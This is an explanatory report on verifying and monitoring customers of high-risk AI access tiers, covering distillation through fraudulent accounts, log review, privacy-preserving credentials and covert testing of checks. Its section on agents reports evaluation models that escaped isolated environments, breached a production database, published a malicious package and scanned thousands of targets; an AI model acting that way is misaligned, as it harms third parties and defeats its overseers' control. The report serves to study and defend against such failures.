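Stolen or borrowed access usually involves a few accounts, but abuse can happen on a much larger scale. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collected its answers to train their own models.

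| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, analysing data, operating computers, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

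Each account made roughly 700 exchanges on average, a normal number for a programmer, and many of the prompts looked harmless on their own. The pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns, with huge numbers of near-identical prompts focused on a few valuable abilities. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Anthropic traced the campaigns through technical data about the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

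The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own. The case involved ordinary accounts, not the later security tiers, but it still matters for those tiers. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because fraudsters had exploited these routes most often. A company that checks each account separately, at sign-up or afterwards, could easily fail to notice that 20,000 accounts have the same owner.

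### Comparing use with the approved purpose

A bad-faith applicant can prepare a convincing application, but to gain anything from access they eventually have to ask the model for help with something harmful. How they use the model can therefore reveal intentions they hid when applying, even if their name, employer and documents are all genuine.

Suppose a firm is granted Red Team Access to test two banks, and a month later its staff ask the model to probe a hospital's network. The hospital may be a new client, so the reviewer asks the firm for the hospital's written permission and calls the hospital, on a number found independently, to confirm it. An honest firm can settle the matter in a day. Because the hospital can deny having given permission, this check can catch a dishonest firm that passed all the earlier ones.

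This works only if the company keeps a record. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has stored prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of its automated filters.

Software scans the logs first, looking for single dangerous requests and for patterns across many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example from Axios in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a student, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

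When software flags a conversation, a person usually decides what the flag means. By default, no one at Anthropic can read stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may open a flagged one. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic's security programme requires human review of flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't support that yet, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings, restrictions and account closure among the possible outcomes, and says the company considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones.

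Monitoring that looks only for harmful content can miss requests that fall outside what a customer was approved to do. The request to probe the hospital might look like any other authorised test unless someone compares it with the application. A company could catch many such requests by giving its monitoring software a short summary of each approval, including details such as the clients, systems or organisms involved. It should then make the summary easy for customers to update, because honest projects often change.

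A 30-day window also makes slow misuse harder to detect, because someone who spreads a project evenly over 90 days never has more than a third of it in the log at once. Keeping the full text for longer would help catch more of this misuse, but a breach would then expose more confidential work. A sensible compromise is to delete the text after 30 days and keep a brief record of each flag, with its date, category and outcome.

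### Customers who want no data kept

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier store their data. Many had bought zero data retention, under which the AI company processes a request and then discards it. Anthropic ended this option for most users of its strongest models in June 2026. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, the company predicted that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

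Each company has since developed a way to monitor use without its staff reading the data. OpenAI announced its system on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

| | Standard logs | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
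|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The AI company or its cloud partner | The customer | The customer |
| Who investigates a flag | The AI company | The customer | The customer, and OpenAI without seeing the text |
| What the AI company's reviewers see | The flagged text | No text, unless the customer chooses otherwise | Only the type and severity of the risk |

OpenAI also offers to store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. A customer who appeals a decision can show OpenAI the relevant text. OpenAI requires Private Safety Processing for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

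Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the autumn, and its *API and data retention* now lists the system among the available arrangements. In the meantime, some eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications. *Covered Models* warns that Anthropic may withdraw this option, for instance after misuse.

Customer-held logs work well when the customer is honest and the problem is a stolen key or a rogue employee. A bank's security team, for example, knows its staff and can often tell within minutes whether a strange request was part of somebody's job. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts.

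The arrangement works badly when the organisation is acting in bad faith, because a front company would receive the alerts about its own misuse and could ignore them. OpenAI's version handles this better, since OpenAI learns the type and severity of the risk and can restrict the account without reading anything. OpenAI also reserves the right to store and read flagged text from particular customers to investigate severe risks. But it promises to notify those customers in writing beforehand, which would warn a guilty customer to stop.

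Both companies limit these arrangements to customers they consider eligible. They should be especially strict in the tiers that unlock attack tools or sensitive biology. There, they could reasonably accept a large bank with known owners and a staffed security team, but not an eight-month-old testing firm, even if it has good reasons for secrecy.

### When to check again

An approval goes out of date as people change jobs and companies change hands. Some events call for a new identity check, while others only call for a question. A company could use rules like these:

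| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A user's login protection lapses | Suspend access and verify the person's identity again |
| A key suddenly appears on an unfamiliar network | Disable the key and contact the customer through known details |
| The customer gets a new owner | Repeat the checks on the organisation |
| The approved project ends | Move the customer to a lower tier |
| Requests don't fit the approved purpose but could be legitimate | Ask for an explanation and hold the most dangerous capabilities back until it arrives |
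| The owner of a target confirms that it never authorised an attack | Withdraw access and preserve the logs |

OpenAI already applies the first rule to individuals. Someone who turns off the required account security or removes their last hardware key can lose their approval. To get it back, they have to restore the settings, verify their identity again with OpenAI and go through another review. This is inconvenient for someone who only mislaid a key, but the checks are repeated because another person could have taken over the account while it was unprotected.

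Regular reviews catch changes that nobody reports. A 75-person red team might lose 15 people a year and forget to remove access for three of them. All three could still have access by the time of an annual review, whereas at a quarterly review there would usually be one at most. The review can be short. The customer confirms each name, and the AI company removes anyone the customer doesn't confirm.

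Withdrawing a customer's approval should require more evidence than suspending a key. Software can suspend a key within seconds, and a mistake interrupts an honest user's work for a few hours if a reviewer is available. Withdrawal may stop that work for months, so a person should make the decision after hearing the customer's side. Narrowing access, which Anthropic's terms also allow, is often a better first step because the customer keeps the help it needs for defence while reviewers look into its other uses.

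### AI agents acting for an approved user

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of them itself. Costa might log in with her hardware key, give an agent a network to test, and leave while it sends thousands of requests. The login proves that she started the session, but not who or what chose each later step.

That matters because an agent can exceed its instructions even when the user is honest. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude models were supposed to take security tests in isolated environments but reached the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find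 four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which models had reached the open internet. Anthropic could not have made that search without stored transcripts.

Nobody in these tests had lied about their identity or purpose. A know-your-customer check judges a person's intentions, and here those were fine. An approved penetration tester's agent could similarly stray from the client's network into a supplier's, and in the logs this would look much like a deliberate attack by the tester.

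The most useful protection is a limit that the agent can't change. The customer can list the permitted systems and have a firewall block everything else. Anthropic requires red teams to control outbound network traffic, which should help if the controls are tight enough. Each agent should also have its own credential that covers only the tools its task needs and expires when the task ends. Reviewers could then see which agent sent a request and who started that agent, and could shut it down without locking out the whole team.

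The customer can require a person to approve steps that could damage a system. This works if the agent asks a few times a day, but if it asks every two minutes, the tester will soon approve every request without reading it.

When an agent goes too far, the AI company has to decide whether to treat the customer as careless, malicious or unlucky. The logs can help if they include the original instructions as well as the agent's actions. A tester who named the right network and stopped the agent as soon as it strayed should keep their access, perhaps with tighter limits on agents. If the tester saw the warnings and let the agent continue, the company can judge that choice as it would any other misuse.

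## Wrongful refusals, privacy and unequal access

Access checks burden honest people even when nobody makes a mistake. Applicants submit a passport and a photo of their face, describe work they may prefer to keep private, and wait for an answer. Some are wrongly refused, and others never apply after seeing the form.

### Honest people who miss out

Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A reviewer can verify a professor at a famous university in minutes, but a biologist at a two-year-old institute in Accra may have a webmail address, few papers and a funder the reviewer has never heard of. Her application takes longer to verify, and a hurried reviewer may refuse it even though nothing in it suggests bad faith.

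Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for applicants like her. The framework also calls for transparent rules and consistent decisions, which are hard to combine with flexibility. A reviewer who is allowed to accept any reasonable explanation will probably accept more from people who seem familiar. Publishing a list of acceptable substitutes, such as a letter from a national academy in place of publications, would help.

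Informal networks exclude people less visibly than formal checks do. One small foundation in the NTI case studies shares biological data mostly with people it already knows, so it hasn't seen a need for formal checks. This is quick and takes little effort for insiders, but outsiders may never learn whom to ask.

Document requirements also exclude other people, because Anthropic refuses expired, damaged and temporary paper documents. Someone waiting for a replacement licence has to wait for access to Claude, and a refugee may have no safe way to renew a passport. Security researchers who publish under a pseudonym may have to reveal who they are, because the name on their evidence must match the one Anthropic verifies.

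People who never apply don't appear in a company's refusal figures. In an invented example, 1,000 people would qualify for a tier:

| | At established institutions | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Would qualify | 600 | 400 |
| Apply | 540 | 200 |
| Get approval | 513 | 150 |
| End up without access | 87 | 250 |

The company sees 77 refusals among 740 applications, or about 10%. But 34% of the people who would qualify have no access, including nearly two-thirds of those outside established institutions. The company could discover this only by asking people who aren't its customers, for instance through professional associations.

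### Approved but still waiting

Approval doesn't guarantee that an academic can use a model, because the university may also have to agree. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) studied this gap between receiving access and having permission to use it.

On 19 September 2026, Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programmes that offer researchers AI models, credits or computing power. Ten met the study's criteria: six from AI developers, three from universities or a consortium, and one from a public agency. The study then recorded each programme's features in two AI-assisted passes, each done without access to the other's answers.

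| Out of ten programmes | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| State who is eligible | 9 | 9 |
| Accept only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Don't say how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Report no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Don't say who is liable for use | 5 | 7 |
| Show no clear route from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 | 9 |

Both passes found only three hidden requirements for institutions in total, though Lavinda had expected many. The programmes explained how to gain access much better than what happened afterwards. The last row is the least reliable, because it combines unclear cases with real obstacles and the two passes classified only five of the ten programmes the same way.

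Lavinda also followed one case at a US university as the recipient of the award, a workspace with 25 seats. Staff were supposed to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI tool, even a free one, so Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data. Eighteen days after the system opened a ticket, nobody had sent a decision, a request for documents or the name of someone who could decide. The university still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the study.

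A single case, reported by a participant, can't show how common such delays are. But where the access period starts at the award, a delay leaves less time to use the access. Lavinda records that Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists grants access for a year, or about half a year for high-risk work. An 18-day wait would use up about a tenth of the shorter period.

The case also suggests a problem with having universities vouch for their researchers, as Feldman and colleagues propose. A university that takes more than 18 days to say whether staff may use a free tool would probably be slow to investigate a researcher's purpose. Researchers at universities with a dedicated office would get access first.

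Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many awards lead to use, how long that takes and whether the work is still active after, say, 90 days. Universities could publish who decides, what evidence they need and how long an answer should take.

### Rules that exclude individuals

Anthropic doesn't let security researchers who work alone go beyond Defense Access, and it doesn't explain why on its programme page. It requires red teams to attest to measures such as background checks on testers, which suggests its concern is that someone working alone has no colleague to check them or notice misuse.

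OpenAI says it limits its biology programme to organisations because information about an applicant's organisation and plans helps it distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no scientific need. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* calls the company's approach conservative and acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

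These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that access should depend on having an employer. A testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with one recent credit for finding a flaw, while a lone researcher with ten can't apply. She could register a company, publish her next discovery under its name and apply then. Anthropic might still refuse, but if it approved her, she would have done more paperwork without coming under any more oversight.

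A fairer rule would admit individuals on stricter terms. The company could confine their work to a test network it hosts, or ask each target's owner to confirm permission before the test. Some researchers would find these conditions too restrictive, but they could decide for themselves whether to accept them.

In biology, the argument for strictness rests on how bad the worst outcome could be. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, expecting to frustrate legitimate users but judging that misuse could be catastrophic. If a restriction costs honest biologists $20 million a year in lost work and a biological attack would cost $100 billion, the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least one in 5,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so this argument could support almost any restriction. It is usually more productive to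 ask whether the same protection could burden honest people less.

### Where the passports and selfies go

Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy for consumer accounts has said that the company may ask users to verify their age or identity. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the data it may collect: an image of the identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, "facial geometry templates" (measurements that software derives from a face), and the result of the check. If this data is stolen, users can't replace their face as they could a passport. Anthropic says that the July changes don't apply to business accounts, which have their own agreements.

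Anthropic says that Persona, which holds the document and selfie images, encrypts them and may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic also says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on identity data. It will disclose data when a valid legal process requires it.

It doesn't say how long the images stay there. Persona tells users that the business requesting the check decides. Anthropic confirms that it decides, but CyberInsider, a security news site, found no retention period in its policy for documents, selfies, videos or face templates. An Anthropic spokesperson didn't give one either, according to The State of AI, a news site. Roblox, a games platform that also uses Persona, says it deletes images immediately after processing. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes a general clause in which OpenAI promises to keep personal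 data only as long as it needs to, again without a fixed period.

How long a vendor keeps people's images determines how much a thief can steal. If a vendor checks 1,000 people a day and deletes the images after a week, a break-in exposes about 7,000 people. If it keeps them for three years, the number is nearly 1.1 million. People can ask Persona to delete their data, but Persona warns that it may have to keep some records for legal reasons.

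Applicants also can't easily tell what else the vendor checks. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible online. The files listed 269 kinds of check, including searches for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were front-end code that every user's device already receives, and that customers choose from the 269 checks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a full list of the checks it has chosen.

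### The Discord leak

The chat platform Discord had asked some users to prove their age. In October 2025, it disclosed that an attacker had broken into 5CA, a customer service contractor, and demanded a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that the attacker may have seen identity photos of about 70,000 users. The attacker claimed to have more than 2.1 million photos, which Discord disputes. The stolen data may also include names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff.

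5CA, a customer service contractor, had the photos because it used them to review appeals about age. The documents at risk were the ones users had to send when they challenged a decision. An AI company could repeat this mistake if it secured its main verification system but let refused applicants email their passports to a help desk.

Promises about deletion can also be hard to interpret. Discord tried Persona for less than a month in early 2026. Discord told users that vendors deleted most documents immediately after confirming a user's age, but Gioino found an earlier version of its help page that allowed up to seven days. Song said that Persona deleted the data as soon as it verified each person.

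If a company deletes applicants' images immediately, a reviewer can't re-examine them to correct a wrong result. The company could instead delete the images of approved applicants at once and let refused applicants choose between immediate deletion and keeping the images for a 30-day appeal. It would still keep a short record of the result and the method.

### Putting a refusal right

Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information, but doesn't promise to give reasons for a refusal. It suggests that people who fail check whether they used the right account and the right type of verification. Applicants who aren't given a reason have to guess what to change when they try again.

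Companies may worry that explaining refusals would help bad-faith applicants pass verification. They can avoid most of this risk by naming the requirement the applicant failed and keeping their fraud signals secret. Telling a firm that its registration is too recent, for example, reveals only what is already on Anthropic's public page.

Accepting alternative evidence helps when the people who need it can provide it. Anthropic lets users retake a blurry photo, try another government document, and contact the company through a form if they run out of attempts. But someone who has no physical government photo ID must depend on the discretion of the person who reads the form.

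Human review can correct mistakes that an automated check would repeat, but it also lets in some dangerous people. Suppose a company has refused 49 honest applicants and 15 dangerous ones, and has wrongly approved 5 other dangerous ones. About half of the refused honest applicants appeal, as do all 15 of the dangerous ones. If reviewers approve 80% of the honest appeals and 20% of the dangerous ones, they admit about 20 more honest people and 3 more dangerous ones, which brings the number of dangerous people with access to 8. For tools that can attack networks, the added risk outweighs the benefit. Reviewers can improve these results by asking for evidence from a new source.

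Anthropic has an appeal form for account bans but mentions none for refused security applications. European data protection law gives people a right to human review of some important decisions that are fully automated. Whether a refusal of AI access is important enough to qualify would depend on the case.

Anthropic gives its security applicants provisional access to a lower tier, which makes waiting less disruptive. Biologists have had a less useful fallback in the company's weaker Opus models.

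Sponsorship can spare people from proving everything themselves. Under Anthropic's plan for scientists, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution goes through verification and can then add the rest of the lab, so a doctoral student needs no publications of her own. An independent scientist still has to find a willing laboratory, which may expect a share of the credit. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders and research collaborations could also sponsor users, which would suit the biologist in Accra if she already works with one.

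### Proving one fact without giving a name

Cryptography offers another way to reduce the privacy cost. Suppose an AI company needs to know only that Ana Costa holds a valid licence as a security tester. A digital credential lets her prove this without showing her name:

1. The licensing body checks her once. It puts a credential on her phone with her name, licence type and expiry date, and signs it digitally. The credential is tied to a secret number that never leaves the phone.
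2. The AI company asks whether she has a valid licence and sends a random number.
3. The phone produces a proof that answers only this question. It includes the random number, so nobody can copy the proof and reuse it later.
4. The company checks the proof with the licensing body's public key. It doesn't have to contact the body, which therefore doesn't learn where she applied.

The simpler way to build such a credential uses hashes, which are digital fingerprints of data. The issuer adds a random number to each fact, computes a fingerprint of the two together, and signs the list of fingerprints. Costa reveals one fact and its random number, and the company recomputes the fingerprint and looks for it on the signed list. Without the random numbers, the company could work out a birth date Costa hadn't revealed by computing the fingerprints of all 36,500 or so birth dates in a century and seeing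 which one matched. But the signed list is the same every time she uses it, so two companies that compare records can tell that they have the same customer.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting Costa convince the company that she has a valid signature without showing it. A simpler example is proving that her phone stores a secret number, say 7. The company knows only that 2 raised to the secret power leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23 (2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13).

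1. The phone picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴ divided by 23, which is 16.
2. The company replies with its own random number, 3.
3. The phone calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. It can do this because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The company checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 8.

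The check works because 16 stands for 2⁴ and 13 for 2⁷, so 16 × 13³ stands for 2²⁵. The company never sees the phone's random 4, so it can't work out the secret from the answer. Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing the challenge or finding the secret by trial is hopeless. They prove longer statements in a similar way, such as "I hold a licence with this body's signature, and it expires after today".

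### Personhood credentials and the European wallet

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed using this kind of cryptography to prove that an account belongs to a real person. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. The person's device would create a different pseudonym for each website. A website could recognise a returning user, but it couldn't link them to their accounts on other websites, even with the issuer's help.

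This would have helped against the 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude's abilities, because each account would have needed a different person's credential. It would do much less to protect a security tier, since criminals can also prove they are real people. Adler and colleagues also discuss the danger of giving issuers too much power, and favour having several issuers. Each person could then get a credential from every issuer, which would loosen the limit on accounts.

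The European Union is introducing a broader system. Every member state must legally offer residents at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets people share selected facts, such as being over 18. Companies that want to request data must register and state what they intend to ask for. Banks and some other private services must accept the wallet by about the end of 2027.

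The wallet's early technical specifications use signed fingerprints, and a group of cryptographers objected in 2024 that these would let companies link a person's visits. Issuers can reduce this linking by giving the phone a batch of credentials and having it use each one only once. An issuer could still recognise its own signature if a company sent it back.

If Anthropic dropped its ban on digital identity documents, Europeans could share less data when verifying their identity, but the biologist in Accra would gain nothing. Companies should therefore offer digital identity wallets as one of several ways to verify identity.

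### What anonymity costs

The less a company learns about a customer, the less it can do when something goes wrong.

| | Photographed ID | Signed fingerprints | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a leak exposes | Document and face | The facts shared and a traceable signature | The facts shared |
| Can two companies recognise the same person? | Yes | Yes, unless each credential works only once | No |
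| Can the company trace misuse to a name? | Yes | With the issuer's help | Not from the proof |

These answers cover only the identity check. A credit card or a work email address can reveal a name however good the cryptography is.

A company that knows a customer only by a pseudonym can still ban them from its own service, but it can't warn other companies about them or give the police a name. It also can't check the customer against a sanctions list, although the credential's issuer could do this and add the result to the credential.

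One compromise is to encrypt the customer's name so that only an independent body can read it, and only after a court order or confirmed misuse. This would restore some accountability, but honest users would have to trust that body, and thieves would have a strong reason to attack it.

Every company that accepts a credential also depends on its issuer. If the licensing body approves an impostor, all of them accept the impostor, and none has a name or photograph that might raise doubts. If someone steals the body's signing key, the thief can produce any number of valid licences. And if the body cancels Costa's licence by mistake, she loses access everywhere at once, and no company has her passport on file as another way to verify her.

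When someone uses a credential, the company can ask the issuer whether it has been cancelled, but the issuer then learns which services that person uses. To avoid this, companies can download the whole list of cancelled credentials, or issuers can make credentials that expire within days.

Anonymous credentials therefore suit tiers where one mistaken approval does limited harm. A developer could use them to let licensed scientists download a low-risk biological tool. A company has good reason to require a tester's name for Red Team Access, where the model will carry out most of an attack. It can still use a credential to confirm her licence without collecting her date of birth or home address.

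## Testing whether the checks work

A company can't tell how well its checks work from the number of applicants it has approved or the number it has caught misusing the model. A careful reviewer could approve a thousand people, but so could one who approves everybody, and a year without known misuse may only mean that nobody noticed any.

Suppose 20 bad-faith applicants apply and a lax scheme approves five of them. Each of the five has an 8% chance of getting caught within a year, because some never misuse their access and others hide it well. The company has about a 66% chance (0.92⁵) of a year with no known misuse. With a much stricter scheme that approved only one of the 20, the chance would be 92%. A clean record is likely under either scheme, so it is weak evidence of which one the company has.

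A covert test is an application made with a false identity or stated purpose to see whether the checks catch it. Because the tester knows the application is false, the company can count every approval as a false acceptance. Researchers and government investigators have run covert tests on firms that set up companies, on banks, and on sellers of radioactive material and synthetic DNA.

### Firms that never asked for identification

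A shell company does no real business but can own assets and hold a bank account. International rules require the firms that set up such companies to find out who really owns them. In 2010 and 2011, researchers invented 21 consultants and emailed 3,773 of these firms, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they needed to supply. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give the results of the 7,146 approaches:

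| Reply | Number |
|---|---|
| None | 4,365 |
| Refusal | 747 |
| Offer that required identification | 1,418 |
| Offer that required no identification | 616 |

Of the replies, 22% offered a company without asking who the customer was. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. A customer needed about 10 approaches on average to get such an offer in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. Over 40% of American firms' replies were such offers. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied less than those in tax havens or developing countries.

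These firms weren't fooled by forged passports, because they never asked for a passport. Better document software would have made no difference.

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two lists of firms differed, so the decline may not be real, but nothing suggests that a decade of new ownership rules helped. Several governments had created public registers of owners in that time. One entry in the British register named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", because these registers record whatever the owner declares.

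### Banks that treated every customer alike

Banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers. To test whether they do, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts (*Banking bad?*, 2024). ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip* (2021), an article by a network of investigative journalists, puts the scale at 12 companies, 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. Some of the companies came from places with a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, while others came from Australia and New Zealand and should have raised no concern.

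Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered emails, but other kinds of risk made little difference to how the banks responded. The researchers also varied the companies' stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million, and banks were no keener on the richer ones, so greed doesn't seem to explain why they treated most risky companies much like the others. Findley and colleagues think habit may explain it better, with staff following the same routine whoever writes to them.

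ICIJ also reports that in about a third of the replies that requested documents, the bank or intermediary did not specify that the documents had to identify the real owner, so any representative's passport might have been enough. The study recorded what banks asked for by email, and some might have asked for more before they opened an account.

In the earlier test of company-formation firms, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms replied less often to customers who showed signs of corruption, but were also less likely to follow the identification rules with them. Firms also complied less when customers offered to pay extra. An AI company that promises closer checks for its riskier tiers should therefore test whether its reviewers do them.

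### A forged licence that nobody checked with the issuer

For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office set up shell companies, forged a licence to possess radioactive material and sent copies to two American vendors. Both vendors asked for proof of a licence but accepted the copies, and sold the investigators an amount of material that could cause permanent injury and, if dispersed, billions of dollars in economic damage. The investigators refused each delivery, so the material never left the control of the vendor or the shipper.

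The vendors had followed the rules, which required only a copy of the licence for this amount. For larger amounts, they would have had to verify the licence with the regulator or through its online system.

A third vendor, based abroad, asked the US state that had supposedly issued the licence, although no US rule required it to. State officials saw that the licence was false and called the FBI, which contacted GAO, and the investigators gave up the purchase. The test covered only three vendors, so it is weak evidence of how often vendors check with the issuer. It does show that the weakness lay in the lack of a required check, since the issuer could recognise the forgery as soon as somebody asked.

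GAO had exposed the same weakness in 2007 and 2016, when its investigators obtained genuine licences through shell companies, altered them, and got vendors to agree to sell dangerous amounts of radioactive material. After the latest test, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed that vendors should verify these licences with the regulator. It planned to require this through a new rule, no earlier than the end of 2023, and declined to issue an immediate order because its officials considered the possible consequences too small. World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud* quotes Daniel Dorman, an NRC executive, as saying that the agency took the recommendations seriously.

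### DNA companies that recognised the danger

In the fourth test, some sellers spotted a problem with the order and shipped it anyway. For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies that make DNA, and fragments of the gene for the toxin ricin from some of them. Each fragment was legal to sell. The buyer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an office with no laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the FBI had approved the test.

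Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped. Only one asked for approval from a biosafety officer, which guidance at the time advised for dangerous sequences. It asked because it had detected ricin, and it shipped the influenza fragments without comment. The results describe screening in October 2023, according to an article posted by the University of Nebraska's medical centre.

The test couldn't show whether most companies had missed the sequences or noticed them and not followed up. But several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens orders voluntarily, told the researchers they had detected the sequences but shipped because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. Several also said that customers would go to less careful competitors if asked for authorisation.

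Warnings alone seem to have changed little. A few weeks after law enforcement officials expected to have spoken with every company, Edison and colleagues placed new, more recognisable orders with eight American companies outside the consortium. All eight shipped the orders, and none verified the buyer's identity or reported the order. Legal duties may work better. After France drew attention in 2024 to its rules on certain DNA fragments, more companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had turned down free ones.

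The DNA and radioactive material tests are a strong argument for testing the whole process. The state regulator could recognise the false licence, and several companies' software could detect the virus. Those parts would have passed separate tests, but the sales would still have gone through.

### Designing a test for an AI company

An AI company should test with several kinds of applicant, because each kind exercises different checks.

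| Test applicant | What is false | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person | Name and documents | Document inspection and record searches |
| Impostor using a volunteer's details | The claim to be that person | Face comparison and contact through known details |
| Real person with a false project | Purpose | References, interviews and project approval |
| Front company | The business | Ownership checks and signs of ordinary trade |
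| Qualified, honest applicant | Nothing | Wrongful refusals and delays |

The company should report these groups separately, since an overall approval rate depends on how many of each it includes. Suppose its checks approve 5% of impostors and 40% of real people with a false project. If 80% of the test applicants are impostors, the overall rate is 12%. If 20% are, the same checks give an overall rate of 33%.

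Test applications should arrive through the normal form and go through every step, including the identity vendor, human review and appeals. The reviewers must not know which applications are tests. EBRC, an engineering biology consortium, follows this approach in its project *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. It plans to send prepared customer profiles and sequences through DNA companies' usual ordering channels, after designing the tests with the companies, law enforcement and security agencies.

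To test whether reviewers treat people fairly and respond to risk, the company can randomly assign details to test applications, as in the shell company study. Two applications could be identical except that one biologist works in Boston and the other in Accra. If reviewers approve the Boston biologist much more often across many such pairs, location is the likely reason. In the shell company study, approaches to the same firm were also spaced at least three months apart to make the test harder to spot.

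The testers need a contact in law enforcement and written permission from someone senior at the company. As the radioactive material case shows, a good check can end in a call to the FBI, and someone has to be able to explain that the application was a test. A private tester can't lawfully forge a passport, so false government documents should come from a government laboratory, as they did in the Homeland Security tests of identity software. For the same reason, companies may need a government's help to test the highest tiers properly.

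An approved test account should never unlock anything dangerous. The system can record the approval and notify the tester while keeping the public safeguards in place, much as the GAO investigators refused their deliveries. Afterwards, the company has to delete the false records it created. An invented person left in a vendor's database could later help a real impostor, and a volunteer who stays on a list of suspected fraudsters could be denied access.

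### How many trials are enough

If the false acceptance rate is p, the chance that n independent test applicants are all rejected is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if nobody passes in 300 trials, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't claim much more. For any large number of trials in which nobody passes, dividing 3 by that number gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate.

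| Trials with no passes | The rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single pass in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Showing a rate as low as 0.1% takes a lot of reviewers' time. If each application takes three hours to review, 3,000 would take 9,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people, and honest applicants would wait longer meanwhile. Small tests are still worth running because they expose large faults. If the true rate is 10%, 30 trials have a 96% chance of producing at least one pass. In the DNA study, which tested only 38 companies, nearly all of them shipped.

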